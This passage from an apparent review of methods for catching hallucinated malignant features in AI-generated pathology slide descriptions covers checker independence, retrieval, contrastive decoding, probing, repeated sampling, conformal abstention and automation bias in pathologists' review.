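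None of these checks tests whether a particular feature is on the slide. In a report of a high-grade carcinoma, "mitoses are frequent" fits the report's other claims, the textbooks and the cancer type, so it can pass all three checks even if the slide shows no mitoses. In the paper's example, three other models misdiagnosed an adenocarcinoma, one as a seminoma (a testicular tumor), one as a squamous cell carcinoma and one as a urothelial carcinoma. Each model listed cell features that suited its own diagnosis, so a check for contradictions would have found little wrong with any of the descriptions.

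The checks also contributed little to the measured improvement. The full system scored 0.440 on reports, and removing any one check lowered this to between 0.418 and 0.431. Removing the agent that selects and combines the answers lowered it to 0.332.

A checker helps only if its errors differ from those of the model it checks. Suppose a model reports nonexistent mitoses on 20 of 200 benign slides, and a checker also raises false alarms on 20 of the 200. If their errors are independent, the checker will wrongly confirm about two of the model's 20 false reports and catch the other 18. If both mistake crushed lymphocytes for mitoses, their errors may fall on the same 20 slides, in which case the checker will catch none. A tester should measure how many of the model's false reports the checker catches, because the checker's overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

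A checker is more likely to repeat a model's errors if the two share components. PathKGen's classifier and report writer both receive the slide through an encoder called TITAN. TITAN is also one of the three classifiers in WSI-Agents, so it would be a poor independent check on a PathKGen report.

A cell detector is a better candidate because it learns from labeled cells and has no language prior. It can still share a visual weakness with the vision-language model, such as mistaking dying cells for mitoses. Neither PathKGen nor WSI-Agents includes a cell detector. To check a claim about mitoses, a program would compare the density of mitoses the detector marks with the density in the description. A detector that makes one false mark per square millimeter would make 400 on a 20 mm by 20 mm piece of tissue, so it can't show whether a single mitosis is present. But it could easily refute ANTONI-α's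 claim of 10 to 15 mitoses per high-power field, which is at least 50 per mm².

A specialist classifier can check a description's overall conclusion. If it classifies a prostate biopsy as benign while the description reports invasion, someone should look at the slide. The classifier's result doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and it can't reveal an invented feature in a description of a real cancer.

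### Retrieval of reference material

Retrieval gives a model reference material to consult before it answers. *Patho-AgenticRAG* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 200,000 pages from over 600 pathology textbooks. The pages are stored as images so that the photographs stay with their captions. For each candidate diagnosis, the system finds 20 entries by keyword, reorders them using the user's image as well, and summarizes the best one for Patho-R1, the model that answers.

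The image contributes little to the search. In a test with 50 questions, the right page came first in 64% of searches by text, 6% by image and 72% by both. The text search starts from the names of the candidate diagnoses, which come from the multiple-choice question. A free description has no such list, so the system would have to rely on the image or on the model's own guess.

Retrieval raised accuracy on PathVQA's yes/no questions from 47.0% for Patho-R1 alone to 80.3%, although 47.0% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Gains on the full PathMMU test were smaller, at 3 to 8 points. All the question-answering tests used closed questions, so they don't show whether retrieval reduces invented features in descriptions.

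Giving a model textbook knowledge could add signs of cancer that the image does not show. A textbook page on carcinoma describes mitoses and necrosis, and a model may copy them into its description of a slide that has neither. PathKGen's result with wrong tumor types shows how strongly supplied knowledge can influence a report. Retrieving similar slides from earlier patients would avoid the textbook wording, but an encoder that confuses healing tissue with cancer would retrieve cancer slides when given healing tissue.

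### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the language prior while the model writes. At each step, the model calculates the probabilities of the next word twice, once with the real image and once with a degraded version, such as a blurred or masked one. As *MAD* (2026) explains, words that depend on the image should score quite differently in the two versions, while words that come from the prior should score about the same. *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines them as

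$$p(y_t)=\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\log p(y_t\mid V,q,y_{<t})-\alpha\log p(y_t\mid V^*,q,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $V$ is the image, $V^*$ the degraded image, $q$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. The strength $\alpha$ is zero for ordinary decoding. If the next word can only be "present" or "absent", $\alpha=1$ gives the results below.

| Situation on a slide without mitoses | "Present", real image | "Present", degraded image | "Present", after correction |
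|---|---|---|---|
| The image weakens the prior, but not enough | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| The model ignores the image | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The model mistakes a dying cell for a mitosis | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

The method corrects the first error, leaves the second unchanged and makes the third worse. It works only if the model already responds to the image in the right direction, and SlideChat, for example, hardly did so on SlideBench.

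Two papers give reasons to doubt that contrastive decoding, a method for reducing hallucinations, works even on the non-medical images it was developed for. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the improvements on POPE, a common benchmark that tests whether models report objects missing from an image, have other causes. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the correction was unrelated to whether the model was hallucinating, even where the model's internal activations revealed whether the object was present. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) cites two medical versions, Med-VCD and VGS-Decoding. There appears to be no published test of the method on histology.

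### Where the error enters

A model might fail to detect that a feature is absent, or it might detect this and still report the feature as present. A probe can help distinguish these two cases. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations, without changing the model.

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) describes a case in which the model and the probe disagreed. The model wrote that an image showed a lobulated mass with a bluish hue, called this characteristic of a cartilaginous tumor and answered "yes". The probe correctly answered "no". According to the paper, the visual details were real, but the model based a false diagnosis on them.

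On 500 PathVQA questions, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 58.6% correctly in writing, while a probe of the same model reached 86.2%. A single yes/no answer proves little because a guess is right half the time, but this is a large difference across many questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the model encodes much of the information it needs but loses it when it generates text.

That conclusion is less secure for pathology than it appears from the numbers. The probe was trained on up to 1,000 labeled examples, while the model answered without any. When the team fine-tuned models on labeled data too, the models' written answers to PathVQA matched the probe's. The probe may also have learned patterns in the questions. The paper reports tests with blank images for two other medical question sets but not for PathVQA. On one of them, VQA-RAD, the probe of Qwen3-VL-8B was right 75.3% of the time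 with the image and 68.4% with a blank one.

A developer could train a probe for each malignant feature on images that pathologists have labeled, then flag any description that contradicts a probe's output. This check would need the same image controls as any other test.

The January 2026 study in which ChatGPT 5.0 browsed veterinary slides points to an earlier stage. Aubreville and colleagues also tested Surfer, a browsing agent from H Company. In one condition, they gave both agents a pathologist's full description of the tissue instead of a slide.

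| Information supplied | ChatGPT 5.0, correct diagnoses | Surfer, correct diagnoses | Pathologist, correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide only | 5.7% | 2.9% | 85.7% |
| Slide, organ and animal's details | 28.6% | 8.6% | 88.6% |
| Written description only | 68.6% | 68.6% | Not tested |

Both agents did far better with the description than with the slide, which suggests that they made most of their errors while finding and describing features. The comparison favors the text somewhat, because an expert had already chosen the relevant features and included everything needed for the diagnosis. But both agents were wrong in 31.4% of cases with the description, so they also made some errors in reasoning.

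The two studies are compatible because MedProb gave its models a ready-made image, while the agents had to find the right area first and often didn't. Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, a report on a July 2026 study in *Nature*, also identifies the first scan across a slide as a weakness of VLMs. A check that uses only the finished text comes too late to fix a poor first scan. Having a pathologist choose the regions might help more, although a model can still misread the cells in them.

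### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling means generating several descriptions of the same slide and keeping only the claims that recur. It requires no access to the model's internals, and it removes claims that appear by chance. If a model reports necrosis in 30% of its descriptions of a slide, at least three of five descriptions will include it only 16% of the time.

The same rule also reinforces errors that the model makes consistently. A false claim that appears in 90% of descriptions will appear in at least three out of five 99% of the time. Every run uses the same model and image, so a strong language prior or a consistent misreading affects them all. Agreement between runs measures how strongly the model favors a claim, not whether the claim is true.

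Majority voting can also discard a correct answer. HistoGPT gave the correct diagnosis in only one of ten reports on the mole described earlier, so a vote would have removed it. Choosing among answers helps only if at least one is right. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a probe to choose among several free-text answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to each of 100 medical image questions. Accuracy rose from 9% to 13%, but perfect selection would have reached only 19%, because the model gave no correct answer to the other 81 questions.

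Changing the input between runs makes the test more demanding. The tester can rotate the image, alter the stain slightly or reword the question. The tester can also add a control run with no image to catch claims that come from the model's prior rather than the image.

### Calibrated confidence and abstention

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. A developer can then set a threshold below which the model abstains. The confidence a model states may not be calibrated, and in the 2026 breast study it barely helped distinguish correct readings from wrong ones. A developer could instead use PathGLS or another automatic score, but its threshold would also have to be set using pathologists' labels.

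Conformal prediction is a more formal way to abstain. In a common version, the developer runs a classifier on patients whose diagnosis is known and gives each patient a score, which is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With 99 such patients and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that is 0.70, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.30 for a new patient. If two labels have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the program keeps only the first and gives it as the answer. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, it keeps both labels and abstains. On average, the program will keep the correct label for at least 95% of patients, if new patients resemble the earlier ones.

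TRUECAM, described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, lets slide classifiers abstain when distinguishing two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It also filters out ambiguous patches and slides outside the classifier's scope. With a 95% target, one classifier abstained on about 15 patients, and the number it misclassified fell from 14 to fewer than 4. Abstention doesn't account for all of this improvement, because TRUECAM also changed the classifier itself. That change alone raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5% with abstention and the ambiguous-patch filter switched off.

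The 95% is an average over all patients, so performance on benign tissue can be much worse. If 90% of patients have cancer and the method keeps the correct label for 99% of them, it can reach 95% overall while keeping the correct label for only 59% of patients with benign tissue. A developer worried about false signs of cancer should calibrate on benign cases separately. TRUECAM's out-of-scope slides showed cancers of other organs, so they didn't test performance on benign tissue.

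TRUECAM chooses between two labels, and its guarantee doesn't cover free text, where a model can make any number of claims. One could adapt the method by fixing a list of features, such as frequent mitoses, necrosis and invasion, and getting a probability for each from the image. The description would mention a feature only if "present" was the only label the method kept. Even with error limited to 5% per feature, many descriptions could contain at least one error, and the model would have to be kept from adding features outside the list.

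Abstaining also creates work, because a pathologist has to examine any feature the model leaves out. The description should list these features as "not assessed", since readers may take no mention of necrosis, for example, to mean that there is none.

### The pathologist's review

In the last check, a pathologist compares the description with the slide. This works only if the description doesn't change what the pathologist sees. No published experiment appears to have tested whether fluent but false descriptions sway people who read tissue images, so the evidence comes from other kinds of AI advice and other kinds of images.

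The closest experiment in pathology tested AI advice given as a number rather than a description. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 HE patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases it turned a correct first judgment into a wrong one. The AI estimate had nearly as much weight in the final estimate as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less.

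Wrong labels had a larger effect in a study of liver cancer, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*. On the hardest cases, pathologists working alone had an accuracy of 0.76. With the assistant, their accuracy was 0.95 when its label was right and 0.31 when its label was wrong. The slides the assistant mislabeled were probably harder for pathologists too, so the wrong labels can't explain the whole drop.

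Radiology studies found similar effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions from a simulated AI system lowered the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The system had been right on the first ten images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also missed more cancers when the AI wrongly indicated none, with sensitivity falling from 71% to 39%.

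Those studies tested numbers, labels and prompts, while a false description also gives reasons. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations with 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. The explanations led to significant over-reliance, which decreased when the readers also saw maps highlighting parts of the image. In pathology, adding such maps could instead increase over-reliance, because the attention maps of current pathology VLMs barely change when a different feature is named.

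Until someone tests this on tissue, it is safer to have pathologists fill in a short checklist before they open the description, as test readers can. The software can then show only where the checklist and the description disagree, with a location for each malignant feature the model reports. This takes longer than reading a finished draft, so it reduces the time the model was supposed to save.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a false description influences pathologists. They would examine benign slides with no description, an accurate one, or the accurate one with an invented sentence about frequent mitoses added, assigned at random. Comparing how often they report frequent mitoses in each condition would show how much the false sentence influences them.
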